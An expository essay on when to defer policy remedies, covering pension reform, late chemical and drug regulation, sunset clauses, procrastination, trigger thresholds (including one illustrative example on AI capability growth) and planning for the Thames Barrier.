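Pierson gave pension promises as an example of rules that become hard to change because people plan around them. These promises also become more expensive to abandon as a scheme ages. Suppose people work for 40 years, draw a pension for 20, and earn a yearly pension of 1% of their wage for each year they work. If wages and the population stay constant, ten years after the scheme starts the government owes about two years' wages per worker for pension rights people have already earned. Once every pensioner has had a full career under the scheme, it owes six years' wages per worker.

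That debt is an obstacle to replacing pay-as-you-go with a funded pension, in which workers save and invest for their own retirement. In the mature scheme there is one pensioner for every two workers, and each pension is 40% of the wage, so each worker contributes 20%. At a return of 3% a year, a worker could save for the same pension by setting aside only about 8%. But a switch would create a *double-payment problem*, because existing pensioners would still need their money. Current workers would have to pay close to 28% at first, 20% for their parents' generation and 8% for themselves.

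In *The Comparative Political Economy of Pension Reform* (2001), John Myles and Paul Pierson argued that this problem largely determined which reforms were possible. Countries that had no large earnings-related pay-as-you-go scheme by about 1980, such as Australia and Switzerland, could build up funded pensions. Countries with mature schemes, such as Germany and France, mostly had to adjust them. The reforms of the 1980s and 1990s fit this pattern well, but countries with large pay-as-you-go schemes also differed from the others in other ways, such as the strength of their unions.

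A government that switches to personal accounts can borrow to avoid charging one generation twice. President George W. Bush proposed in 2005 to let workers put part of their payroll tax into such accounts, and the government would have borrowed to pay existing pensioners. As Auerbach explains, that would have turned an unwritten debt to future pensioners into a written debt to bondholders. Borrowing would have spread the second payment across later taxpayers without eliminating it. Chile switched in 1981, under a dictatorship, and paid the old pensions out of the general budget. More than two dozen countries have since switched fully or in part, so the switch is possible despite the expense of paying twice. Some could not sustain it. Argentina and Hungary later took over most of the private accounts.

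### Waiting for a better forecast

All this assumes the forecasts are roughly right. In 2013 the former Treasury secretary Lawrence Summers said basing policy on budget forecasts more than ten years ahead was "kind of a crazy thing to do", because even five-year forecasts had an error range of about 10% of national income. Perhaps Congress should find out how large the problem is before it imposes painful remedies.

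Auerbach replies that uncertainty is a reason to save more. An extra dollar is worth most when things turn out badly, so a government that might face a larger deficit than it expects should put more aside, much as a household buys fire insurance. This argument depends on people being prudent in Gollier and colleagues' sense, meaning that they save more when the future becomes riskier. Most economists accept that assumption, but it doesn't settle whether a government should wait for better information.

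That depends on what the information could change. The size of the remedy is very uncertain, because the trustees project a 75-year deficit of 0.64% of payroll under optimistic assumptions and 9.42% under pessimistic ones. But even under the optimistic assumptions, which the trustees consider unlikely, the retirement fund runs out in 2035. Waiting is most valuable when good news might make the remedy unnecessary, as with the town's filter, but that is unlikely here. Congress could make a small change now with little risk of regretting it, and leave the rest until it knows more.

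The better argument for waiting is that some pension reforms are irreversible for the people they affect. If a government cuts the pensions of people aged 85 and learns ten years later that it didn't need to, most of them will have died before it can repay them. Auerbach and Hassett (1999), in *Uncertainty and the Design of Long-Run Fiscal Policy*, modeled this with several generations alive at once. When the government could change policy whenever it liked, uncertainty was generally a reason to act sooner. When it could change policy only rarely, it saved even more if it acted, but it was also much more likely to do nothing when the budget needed tightening, which they call "occasional periods of apparent irresponsibility".

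A later version, *Optimal Long-Run Fiscal Policy* (Auerbach and Hassett 2002), assumes that one major reform rules out another for a generation. Reforming now then gives up the valuable option of waiting, as building the factory did in Pindyck's example, so a sensible government may leave a bad system alone for a while. The assumption is fairly realistic for the United States, where the last major Social Security reform was 43 years ago. But this argument for delay depends on the difficulty of legislating twice, so it is much weaker for a scheme that can adjust without new legislation.

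Delay also leaves the risk with people who are less able to deal with it. Auerbach notes that a 40-year-old worker who learns that their pension will be smaller can save more or plan to retire later, while a 65-year-old has few such choices. If Congress waits 25 years for better information, today's 40-year-olds will be 65 when they learn of any cut.

### When governments act

Perhaps governments can safely wait because they will act once the pressure is great enough. Beetsma and Romp (2021), in *OECD Pension Reform*, tested this on every pension reform that 23 countries passed between 1970 and 2017. They sorted each country's years into those when it made pensions less generous, those when it only made them more generous, and those without reform. They then looked at which economic and demographic changes came with each.

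Governments mostly cut pensions when the economy was weak and expanded them when it was strong. Neither changes in a country's own demographic forecast nor the demographic pressure built up since its last reform clearly affected the timing. Ageing still mattered in the long run, because cuts became more likely as the average forecast for all the countries worsened. There were almost four times as many years with cuts in the second half of the period as in the first.

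Beetsma and Romp explain this by assuming that reform has a fixed political cost, so a government reforms only if the gain exceeds it. Demographic forecasts change a little each year, whereas a recession changes the budget a lot, so a recession usually prompts reform before demographic pressure alone would. In their model, a government can even postpone reform safely, because the next recession will force it to act before the scheme gets into serious trouble.

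That is a rather optimistic view of the fourth condition, that someone will act in time. The data record whether a government passed a reform, not whether the reform was large enough. The United States has been through several recessions since 1983, including the severe one that began in 2007, without fixing Social Security. Reforms during recessions also impose losses when people can least afford them.

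Governments sometimes accept costs early. *The Politics of When* (Jacobs, 2008) compares American and British pension reforms and finds the usual description of Britain as the more radical country misleading. Margaret Thatcher's government passed deep cuts in 1986, but they would not take full effect until 2010, and future pensioners would bear most of them. The American reforms of 1977 and 1983 cut benefits less but imposed large costs at once. The 1977 tax rises came to more than 0.4% of national income a year within four years. The 1983 tax rises and benefit cuts exceeded 0.5% a year until 1989, and the government then expected decades of surpluses.

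Jacobs explains the difference between British and American pension reform by looking at organised groups such as employers and unions, which pay more attention to the distant future than most voters do. These groups will accept costs now to avoid larger ones later, but they would rather make somebody else pay. They are therefore most likely to accept early costs when political institutions prevent them from shifting the problem onto others. Britain's centralised government made such a shift easy, while the division of power in the United States made it much harder. Elections and the number of people who can block a law don't explain the difference, because Thatcher had a large majority and few obstacles, while in Washington many more people could have stopped the reforms.

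Britain also had a younger scheme to cut. Its earnings-related pension had started only in 1978, so few people had earned much from it by 1986, and the double-payment problem was still small. With only two countries to compare, we cannot tell how much of the difference came from the scheme's age and how much from their institutions. A deadline mattered in Washington too, since Congress passed the 1983 reform only a few months before the money would have run out.

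The American reforms also achieved less than their supporters hoped. The government expected the 1977 reform to last until 2029 and the 1983 reform to keep the system solvent until about 2060. The 1977 reform lasted six years. The early surpluses helped later taxpayers only if they didn't lead the rest of the government to borrow more, and economists disagree about whether they did.

### Sweden's automatic adjustment

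In the 1990s Sweden tried to create a pension scheme that wouldn't need new legislation each time the forecasts changed. Its old scheme based pensions on people's best 15 years of earnings and was becoming unaffordable as growth slowed. Five parties agreed on the principles of a new scheme in 1994, and parliament passed the main laws in 1998. People born before 1938 stayed under the old rules, those born from 1938 to 1953 got a mixture, and younger people moved entirely to the new ones.

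Swedish pension contributions are 18.5% of pensionable income. Of those 18.5 points, 2.5 go into invested accounts and the other 16 still pay for current pensions. The government records the 16 points in a *notional account*, which contains no money but normally grows in line with average earnings. When someone retires, the government divides their balance by a number based on life expectancy at that age. If lifespans rise, new pensions fall unless people work longer. By keeping most of the system pay-as-you-go, Sweden avoided most of the double payment, in which workers fund current pensions while also saving for their own.

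The scheme could still promise more than it could afford, for example if the number of workers fell. In 2001 parliament added an automatic balancing mechanism, which uses the ratio

balance ratio = (contribution asset + buffer fund) / pension liability

The ratio is the contribution asset plus the buffer fund, divided by the liability. The contribution asset is the estimated value of future contributions, the buffer fund is money saved from earlier surpluses, and the liability is everything the scheme owes. If the ratio falls below 1, the government multiplies the yearly increase in accounts and pensions by the ratio. When the ratio recovers, accounts and pensions grow faster than earnings until they have caught up.

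The financial crisis of 2008 reduced the value of the buffer fund, and the mechanism came into use in 2010. The earnings index had risen by 0.3%, and the balance ratio was 0.9826. Swedish pensions start relatively high and then rise 1.6% a year more slowly than earnings, so the adjustment was

1.003 × 0.9826 / 1.016 = 0.970

Pensions from the notional accounts fell by 3.0% in 2010 and by another 4.3% in 2011. They rose in the next two years, then fell by 2.7% in 2014. By 2018 they had caught up with the earnings index, but pensioners did not get back what they had lost in the meantime.

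Politicians softened the mechanism's effect. Under the original rules the first ratio would have been 0.9672, and pensions would have fallen by about 4.5%. In 2009 the parties agreed to value the buffer fund at its average over three years, which reduced the cut and spread it out. The government also lowered income tax for pensioners, with an election due in September 2010. The cuts still went ahead that year without anyone having to propose them.

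The United States has an automatic adjustment as well, because Social Security may not spend money it doesn't have. But that rule has no effect until the reserves run out, when it would cut retirement benefits by 22% at once. Sweden's largest cut in any year was 4.3%. Few people expect Congress to let the American cut happen, so workers have little idea what to prepare for.

Barr and Diamond (2008) point out that a scheme like Sweden's stays solvent if benefits always adjust to the available money, but pensions may then become too low to live on. In 2021 Sweden began paying a supplement from the general budget to many pensioners with low or moderate pensions.

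## Regulation before and after an industry grows up

When Sweden redesigned its pensions in the 1990s, its politicians knew roughly how many pensioners there would be in 2030. Lawmakers have no such forecast of a new technology's harms. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described this difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people could easily change it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Waiting therefore gives lawmakers more knowledge of the harms but makes them harder to remedy.

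Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908, changing how people built and used cars would have been easy, but nobody could have predicted how cars would affect the air or social life. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, explains that young technologies are still changing and their effects become evident only as people deploy them widely and build them into the economy. This limits how much advance study can help.

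The example also shows that ignorance is sometimes avoidable. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and by 1925 several American public health scientists were warning that it would poison people. The United States did not ban it for road vehicles until 1996. One reason was what Collingridge called the "Kehoe problem", after the leading authority on lead in the 1930s. The field had few independent experts, and a field like that can stay ignorant for a long time. Genus and Stirling write in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* that Kehoe's findings led to a mistaken limit for safe exposure.

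Collingridge thought that better forecasting would not solve the problem, and advised people to choose technologies whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply. That means keeping several options open, preferring low fixed costs, and using many small units instead of a few huge ones that need special infrastructure. Large irrigation schemes, nuclear power and the US space shuttle all had the features he warned against, such as long lead times and high capital costs.

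Croy objects that keeping mistakes correctable costs money, and that nobody can decide how much to spend on it without forecasting how bad the mistakes will be. In 1908, for example, nobody could have said how much to spend on monitoring air pollution. Croy would settle for having some easily corrected designs among those under development. The objection is fair against spending without limit on flexibility, but an engineer can see on the first day that one design has half the fixed cost of another, and can prefer it if the two are otherwise about equally good.

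### Chemicals already on the market

The US Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before making a new chemical. More than 62,000 chemicals were already in commerce. The Act "grandfathered" them, meaning it exempted them from the new rule (Bergeson and Engler, 2026, *TSCA Chemical Safety*). EPA could still restrict these chemicals, but it had no duty to review them.

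EPA also had little power to find out which chemicals were dangerous. To order tests, it first had to find that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, which often required the information it wanted from the tests. *What the “New TSCA” Has Accomplished* (Marrapese, Watson and Amick, 2026) counts only one final, enforceable rule on an existing chemical in the Act's first 40 years. That rule covered PCBs, a family of industrial oils. EPA banned most uses of asbestos in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, struck down the ban in 1991 because the agency had not properly considered milder measures such as warning labels.

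Congress reformed the Act in 2016. EPA no longer has to choose the least burdensome remedy, and it does not consider cost when judging whether a chemical is too risky. It must keep at least 20 chemicals under evaluation and take each one from selection to final rule within seven years. The table combines the review by Marrapese and colleagues with the October 2026 update of EPA's *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA*.

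| Group of existing chemicals | Number |
|---|---|
| In commerce when the Act passed | over 62,000 |
| On EPA's 2014 list for evaluation | 90 |
| Final evaluation since 2016 | 22 |
| Final rule after an evaluation | 5 |
| Restricted under a faster procedure for persistent poisons | 5 |

Ten chemicals in ten years is far better than one in forty. But at 22 evaluations a decade, EPA would need about 41 years to evaluate a list of 90, and the rules come after the evaluations. EPA finished evaluating the solvent 1-bromopropane in August 2020 and should have issued a final rule within two years, but in October 2026 it still had only a proposal. A court-approved settlement requires EPA to finish ten more evaluations by the end of 2026, and by late October it had published drafts of nine.

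Rules that EPA finishes may not last. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit threw out one of the five, the rule on the solvent methylene chloride, along with the finding of risk behind it. *The East Fork Decision* (Bergeson, 2026) reports that the judges found the agency's analysis arbitrary and not supported by the "substantial evidence" the Act requires, a stricter test than most federal rules must meet. EPA planned to amend two of the other four, according to *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (Beveridge & Diamond, 2026). In July it also postponed worker-protection deadlines for two chemicals, giving companies longer to install air monitors and safety devices (Borst, 2026, *EPA pushes back safety requirements for 2 chemicals*).

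Asbestos has taken the longest to regulate. In March 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos still in use. Chemical companies sued because they thought the ban went too far, and a steelworkers' union sued because it thought the ban did not go far enough. On 19 November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges because none of the challengers had shown a right to sue, as Judge Engelhardt wrote in *Texas Chemistry Council versus United States Environmental Protection Agency*. According to Gelman (2026) in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, this is the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal.

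By then, most asbestos use had already ended. Americans used about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 and only a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s, largely because injured workers sued and buyers turned to other materials. The ban doesn't cover asbestos already in buildings. EPA should have proposed a rule on that by December 2025, and now promises one by June 2027.

### Drugs already on the market

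From 1938, American drug companies had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug was safe, but not that it worked. After the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress passed the drug amendments of 1962, which required evidence of effectiveness from well-controlled studies. After a two-year grace period, the amendments also applied to drugs the FDA had approved since 1938.

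The FDA could not review thousands of products alone. In 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences, which set up 30 panels of specialists and delivered their ratings over the next three years. Acting on the ratings took much longer. By 1984, the FDA had found 2,225 of 3,443 products effective and 1,051 ineffective, and 167 cases were still open. Nearly a third of the products had to leave the market, but the process took 22 years, and patients kept paying for ineffective drugs in the meantime.

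Lawsuits caused some of the delay. When the FDA moved against Panalba, a profitable combination of two antibiotics, its maker Upjohn fought the decision until an appeals court ruled for the agency in 1970. The American Public Health Association sued the FDA over its slowness, and in 1972 another court ordered the agency to speed up. The Supreme Court helped the FDA in 1973 by ruling that it could refuse a full hearing to a company that had no adequate study.

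That ruling points to the main difference between drugs and chemicals. A drug company lost its approval if it lacked good evidence, whereas a chemical company could keep selling without it until EPA had built a case against the product. The FDA also had a much shorter list to review, and doctors could usually replace a useless drug with a better one. A factory that relies on a solvent may have to replace its equipment to stop using it.

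Europe has since tried putting the burden of proof on chemical companies too. Under its REACH regulation, which took effect in 2007, companies had to register both old and new chemicals or stop selling them. By the last main deadline in 2018 they had registered about 21,500 substances, though regulators found that many of the files lacked required data. Shifting the burden can produce a lot of information even in an old industry. Regulators still have to decide what to restrict, and those decisions have also been slow in Europe.

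Regulating the drug market after it had grown also left gaps. Some drugs from before 1938 stayed exempt, and companies sold others without approval for decades. Colchicine, an old gout remedy, had no approved single-ingredient version until 2009. The company that ran the trials received exclusive rights and raised the price from about 10 cents a pill to nearly $5. Patients got better information about doses, but earlier regulation might have spared them the price increase.

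### Steamboat boilers

American steamboats were killing many people long before Congress regulated them effectively. The federal patent commissioner estimated in 1848 that 233 boiler explosions since 1816 had killed more than 2,500 people. In April 1838 the boilers of the *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, and Congress passed its first steamboat law that July.

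The 1838 law required inspections but did not define a safe boiler. District judges appointed the inspectors, but few judges knew anything about boilers, and most people who did had a stake in the business. Lack of knowledge was only part of the problem, because Congress left out most of the detailed rules recommended in 1836 by the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia scientific society that had studied explosions with federal money.

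Explosions continued, and in August 1852 Congress passed a much stronger law. It required inspectors to test boilers with pressurised water, restricted boiler materials, set maximum pressures, and required pilots and engineers on passenger boats to obtain licences. The historian John Burke, in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), credits the law with a marked fall in deaths from explosions. Ferries, tugs and freight boats were exempt, and their boilers kept exploding, which suggests that the rules caused the fall.

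Some owners and officials still broke the steamboat safety rules. In 1865 the *Sultana* exploded near Memphis with a badly repaired boiler and more than 2,000 people on board, several times its legal limit. More than 1,100 of them died. In 1871 Congress created a national inspection service and brought most of the previously exempt boats under it.

Late regulation was relatively easy here because a steamboat on the western rivers lasted only about five years, so owners would have replaced almost the whole fleet within a decade of a new rule anyway. Inspectors could also see the fault, test for it and keep an unsafe boat in port. But people died in the 14 years between the two laws, when the remedy was already known.

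### The red flag

Opponents of early regulation, including AI laws, often cite Britain's Locomotive Acts. The first, in 1861, limited road locomotives to 10 miles an hour in the country and 5 in towns. The 1865 Act cut these limits to 4 and 2 and required a crew of three, one of whom had to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament wrote these rules for steam engines that weighed up to 14 tons, frightened horses and had already killed people. It did not exempt light vehicles until 1896, and in the popular account this delay is why Britain lost its lead in cars.

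The dates do not fit a thirty-year delay. Karl Benz patented his petrol car in 1886, so for its first two decades the Act had no such cars to hold back. Britain's steam coaches of the 1830s had failed long before the first Act, mainly because of high road tolls and competition from railways. Parliament dropped the national requirement for a flag in 1878 and let the person in front walk only 20 yards ahead. British manufacturers also did good business in heavy traction engines while the Acts were in force.

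The Acts probably did real harm in their last five to ten years. Few people would buy a fast vehicle if someone had to walk in front of it, and French companies were building up a car industry in the meantime. But Britain caught up with most of its rivals. In 1913 it made about 34,000 motor vehicles, compared with 45,000 in France and about 20,000 in Germany. American companies made about 485,000, and a law that Parliament had relaxed 17 years earlier can hardly explain that gap. S. B. Saul's *The Motor Industry in Britain to 1914* (1962) put more weight on British engineers being more interested in the product than in making it cheaply. Historians now tend to treat the Acts as one cause of the industry's late start, not as the reason for its later troubles.

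Parliament erred by writing rules for a category, the road locomotive, that later included a very different machine. A weight threshold would have exempted light cars. The rules lasted partly because the people who would have gained from repeal were not yet in business in Britain. Repeal came soon after they organised. Motorists and engineers founded the Self-Propelled Traffic Association in December 1895, and Parliament passed the new Act the following August.

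### Why both kinds of rule persist

Late rules are hard to add partly because retrofitting a factory can cost far more than building it to comply from the start. But owners who have already invested can also be easier to regulate. Suppose a company will build a plant only if it expects to earn at least 10 a year above running costs, and it expects 12. A rule that costs 5 a year would stop the project if it passed before construction. If the plant already exists, the same rule leaves the owner earning 7, which is better than closing it. The owner will probably comply if the rule passes, but has good reason to fight it first.

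Owners are also better organised than the people a rule would protect. A solvent manufacturer knows what a ban would cost, while a worker does not yet know whether the solvent will make them ill in twenty years. Companies sometimes ask for regulation, however. By 2016 a growing number of differing state laws had given chemical companies a reason to want one federal system. The largest American meatpackers came to support federal inspection in 1906, after reports of filthy plants had scared off customers and it was settled that taxpayers would pay for the inspections.

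Lawmakers often overcome opposition to new rules by grandfathering, or exempting existing equipment. This can be fair to people who invested under the old rules, and it does little harm if the old equipment soon wears out. But the exemption makes old equipment more valuable, so owners keep it longer.

Suppose a new power plant costs 100 a year, including construction. An old one costs 80 a year to run, rising by 2 every year, so its owner will replace it after 10 years. The old plant emits 3 units of pollution a year and a new one emits 2. The government now requires new plants to emit only 1, which adds 15 to their yearly cost, and exempts old ones. The owner will now wait 17.5 years to replace the old plant. During the extra 7.5 years, it emits 1 unit a year more than its replacement would have without the rule. After that, the rule saves 1 unit a year. Cumulative pollution is therefore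 higher from year 10 to year 25 than it would have been without the rule.

American air pollution law has had this problem since the 1970s. It set strict standards for new power plants but exempted most old ones unless their owners modified them, which led to long-running litigation over repairs and upgrades. Courts still hear disputes over which changes to a major pollution source should trigger a new review. In July 2026, a federal appeals court sided with EPA in one of them, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs EPA's Pollution Review Regulation Process*.

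Chemical regulation has the same bias. In June 2026 the EPA had a backlog of 571 notices about new chemicals and new uses, according to Beveridge & Diamond, and it routinely missed its 90-day limit for reviewing them. Some of those chemicals may be safer than the ones they would replace, and companies can keep selling the older ones during the wait.

Early rules are similarly hard to remove, because companies adapt to them and come to benefit from them. In 1938 Congress gave a federal board control of routes and fares in the young airline industry, and grandfathered the airlines already flying. Between 1950 and 1974 the board received 79 applications from companies wanting to start scheduled services, and granted none. When Congress considered opening the market in the 1970s, most of the established airlines objected at first. Few people lobbied for the companies that would have competed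 with them, because those companies did not exist.

Officials have their own reason to be cautious, because people will blame them if they drop a safety rule and someone dies, whereas nobody can identify the products that a rule prevented. That doesn't mean every old rule is too strict. EPA's retreat after 1991 shows that officials can also do too little for decades with few consequences for themselves.

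### Do expiry dates help?

A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, while a review clause only requires someone to look at the law again. Both seem to suit Collingridge's dilemma, because lawmakers could act early and correct the rule once they knew more.

Legislatures usually renew laws that are due to expire. Britain's Motor Car Act of 1903, which raised the speed limit to 20 miles an hour, was supposed to last three years. Parliament could not agree on a replacement and kept extending it until 1930, long after most drivers had stopped obeying the limit. When Congress passed the Patriot Act after the attacks of September 2001, it put an expiry date on 16 surveillance powers. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. The other two lapsed in 2020 after several extensions.

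In 1976 Colorado became the first American state to pass a sunset law. Eventually 36 states had one, but about a dozen later repealed or suspended theirs because the reviews took a lot of work and led to few closures. Texas kept its law and gave it a permanent staff. Since 1977 the state has abolished about 40 agencies and merged or transferred about 50 more, although some of these agencies were small or inactive and might have closed anyway.

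Occupational licences are a harder test, because members of a licensed trade care much more about the licence than their customers do. Thornton and Timmons's *The de-licensing of occupations in the United States* (2015) found only eight cases in 40 years of a state removing one, although many states had reviewed their licences under sunset laws. States later restored some of the eight.

Review clauses have a similar record. GAO, the federal auditor, reported in 2007 on more than 1,300 reviews that nine agencies had made of their own rules over about five years. Reviews required by law mostly led to no change, while voluntary reviews led to changes more often. This suggests that a required review date is a poor substitute for someone who wants to know whether the rule works. But agencies presumably chose to review rules they already suspected were faulty, so the comparison doesn't prove that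 required reviews are useless.

An expiry date also gives bargaining power to anyone content to let the law lapse. EPA's authority to collect fees from chemical companies, which help pay for its evaluations, was due to end on 30 September 2026. By June, committees in both houses of Congress had drafted bills to renew it, and both drafts would also have changed other parts of the Act significantly. This is a danger for a safety rule, because the industry will take part in the renewal and the people at risk may not.

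Lawmakers can instead put the expiry date on the exemption. This gives owners of old equipment time to recover their investment, and the new rule then applies to everyone unless the legislature acts. The 1962 drug amendments set such a date for drugs approved since 1938, but the 1976 chemicals law set none for its exemption.

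## Promises to act later: triggers, lead times and broken commitments

Every deferral depends on a promise to act later, and the fourth condition often fails even when the people who made the promise meant it. For example, an exemption's expiry date is only a promise, because a legislature can extend the exemption when that date arrives.

### How reasonable delays add up

While living in India for a year, the economist Akerlof agreed to post a box of clothes to the United States for a friend who had left it behind. Posting it would take about a day's work. Every morning for more than eight months, he decided to post it the next morning (Akerlof, *Procrastination and Obedience*, 1991).

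Akerlof's explanation is that people exaggerate the burden of doing a task today compared with doing it tomorrow. One more day's delay does little harm, so even a slight exaggeration is enough to make waiting seem better, and the same reasoning applies again the next day.

The owner of the leaking roof would do best to repair it after two or three years. Suppose a bill due today feels 5% larger than it is, and the owner always expects to be more level-headed next year. The owner will then put off the repair until the coming year's harm exceeds 1,025, which takes eight years. None of the extra years costs more than about 340 in present value, but together they cost nearly 1,100.

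It helps to know one's own tendency to procrastinate. In *Doing It Now or Later*, O'Donoghue and Rabin (1999) imagine someone who must skip one of four Saturday films to write a report. The films get better each week, so missing them would mean a loss of 3, 5, 8 or 13, but this person counts any future loss at half its size. If they naively expect to be free of this bias from next week, they put the report off in the first week because 3 is more than half of 5. They delay again in the second week because 5 is more than half of 8, and in the third because 8 is more than half of 13, so they have to write the report in the fourth week and miss the best film.

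A person who foresees all this still skips the first Saturday. On the second, they know that if they wait, they will wait again on the third, so they compare 5 with half of 13 and write the report. Someone with no bias would have written it on the first Saturday, giving up only 3. Rabin and O'Donoghue conclude that when a task requires an immediate sacrifice, a small bias can severely harm only naive people.

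According to *Procrastination and Impatience*, some economists use "procrastination" only for unplanned postponement, which happens when people are wrong about what they will do later. They call planned postponement "delay". People who defer a remedy are claiming that their postponement is delay, and their past forecasts of their own actions are a fair test of that claim. For example, an agency that has said "next year" for three years in a row has made three wrong forecasts.

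Organisations can drift in the same way even when nobody makes a mistake. The manager who would pay for a remedy this year may have left by the time the harm arrives, and the next manager faces the same choice. A promise can also stop being in its maker's interest. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain. A government might do best to announce that it will never protect houses there, so that nobody builds any. But once people have built houses, protecting them becomes the better policy, and builders who foresee this will ignore the announcement. Economists call this problem *time inconsistency*, meaning that the planner will not want to carry out today's best plan later.

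Planners can guard against both problems with a trigger, an event or level set in advance at which they will act. Nobody then has to reopen the question every year. Sweden's balance ratio is such a trigger, and it led to pension cuts in an election year.

### Where to put the trigger

A trigger has to fire early enough to leave time for the remedy. If the remedy takes L months to put in place and people need N months to notice that the trigger has fired, it must fire at least L + N months before the harm. For a danger that grows steadily and doubles every d months, that means

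trigger level = dangerous level × 2^(−(L + N)/d)

If a response has a lead time of 24 months, the trigger takes 3 months to notice, and the measure of capability doubles every 6 months, the measure will double 4.5 times in those 27 months. Since 2^4.5 is about 22.6, the trigger must be set at about 1/23 of the dangerous level. A committee that waited until the measure reached half the dangerous level would have only 6 months left to do 24 months of work, yet most people would think a trigger at 1/23 far too early.

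The table shows the latest safe trigger as a share of the dangerous level, still allowing 3 months to notice.

| Lead time | Doubles every 4 months | Every 6 months | Every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 21% | 35% | 59% |
| 12 months | 7% | 18% | 42% |
| 24 months | 0.9% | 4.4% | 21% |

Shortening the lead time makes it safe to wait longer. If planners do half of a two-year job in advance, perhaps by training staff and drafting procedures, they can raise the trigger in the middle column from 4.4% to 18%.

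The growth rate is uncertain, and it can change after someone has set the trigger. One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks, in human working time, that a model can reliably complete alone. The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO* reports that this length had been doubling every seven months as of March 2025, and that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, later put the pace at closer to every four.

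Suppose, for illustration, that models become dangerous once they can complete tasks of 160 hours, about a working month, and that the remedy again needs 27 months in all. The trigger should then be set at 11 hours if task length doubles every seven months, or at an hour and a half if it doubles every four. If a planner set it at 11 hours just before growth sped up to the faster rate, models would reach the dangerous level about 15 months after the trigger, with the remedy still almost a year away. Anthropic put Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, at 12 hours. On these assumptions, that is past the trigger at either growth rate, and work on the remedy should already have started.

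### False alarms and moving lines

Measurements are also noisy. If the measure can be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, a cautious planner will halve the trigger in the first example, to about 1/45 of the dangerous level. If the measure then reads double the true value, the alarm will come 39 months before the danger instead of 27, a year too early.

Stephens, Bell and Lawrence (2018), in *Developing signals to trigger adaptation to sea-level rise*, found that coastal planners could be confident of designing triggers that fire before a coast reaches its limit, but could not easily avoid acting too early. They recommend monitoring political, social, economic and cultural signals as well as sea level.

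How many false alarms to accept depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. Suppose acting needlessly costs 1, and failing to act when the danger is real costs 9 more than acting in time. Acting is then worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 10%, and nine in ten alarms that only just reach that level will be false. A trigger that never gives a false alarm is therefore probably set too late. But people who have sat through several false alarms tend to ignore the next one. False alarms are easier to tolerate if the early triggers call only for cheap steps, such as buying land or drafting a rule, and the expensive steps are left to later triggers.

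As a trigger gets close, the people who will bear the burden of obeying it often find faults in it. They may be right, because people learn a lot about a measure by using it. Outsiders will struggle to tell a correction from an excuse, but they can check whether the changes all loosen the trigger. If the corrections are honest, some should make it stricter.

### The Thames Barrier

Flood planners in London have deliberately and publicly deferred a very large decision. The Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, protects the city from North Sea storm surges. It opened about thirty years after the need for it became clear. A catastrophic flood in 1953 created the pressure for a barrier, officials chose the site in the late 1960s, work began in 1974, and the Queen opened it in 1984 (The Greenwich Wire, 2026).

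The sea will eventually be too high for the present defences, but nobody knows how soon. Building the next barrier too early could put it in the wrong place or make it the wrong height. The Environment Agency, which runs the Thames Barrier, therefore published a plan in 2012, Thames Estuary 2100, that set out several possible courses, or pathways, and dates for choosing between them. The two favourites were upgrading the existing barrier and building a new one downstream at Long Reach.

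The agency checks on the estuary every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to the Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*. The ten-year review of 2021 looked at ten indicators, as the University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) explains. They included sea level, river flows, and the people and property in the flood plain. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what changed afterwards:

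| Task | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Time for planning upgrades downstream of the barrier | 5 years | 10 to 15 years |
| Upgrade downstream defences by | 2040 | 2040 |
| Upgrade upstream defences by | 2065 | 2050 |
| Decide what will replace the barrier by | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have it working by | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency also put other options back on the list, including flood storage and a barrier at Gravesend Reach, because their costs and benefits had moved closer together. It will reassess all of them by 2030. Deferral worked as it should here, because the planners learned something during the wait and brought two deadlines forward as a result.

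But they may still be late. In August 2026, senior officials told the Financial Times that the barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Rosanes reports in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner* that a replacement could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion, compared with earlier public estimates of £6 billion to £9 billion. If construction takes 30 years, a barrier for 2070 needs a decision by 2040, so the published plan leaves no room for delay. A barrier for 2060 needs a decision by 2030, and one for 2050 needed a decision by 2020. If construction takes only 20 years, the agency has until 2030 to decide on a barrier for 2050, or until 2040 for one in 2060.

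The date moved because of wear on the gates. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (London Climate Change Partnership, 2023) reports that in the 2021 review the sea was rising at about the rate planners had expected, so they saw no reason to change the 2070 date. But the agency was closing the gates more often than its engineers had planned. Its guidance sets a limit of 50 closures a year, according to PreventionWeb's *How protected is London from flooding?*. The barrier closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, and officials now expect that many every year by 2035. Frequent closures also leave less time for maintenance. The 2021 review found that defences were deteriorating faster and that the agency needed to understand closures better, but the planners had not yet set a new date.

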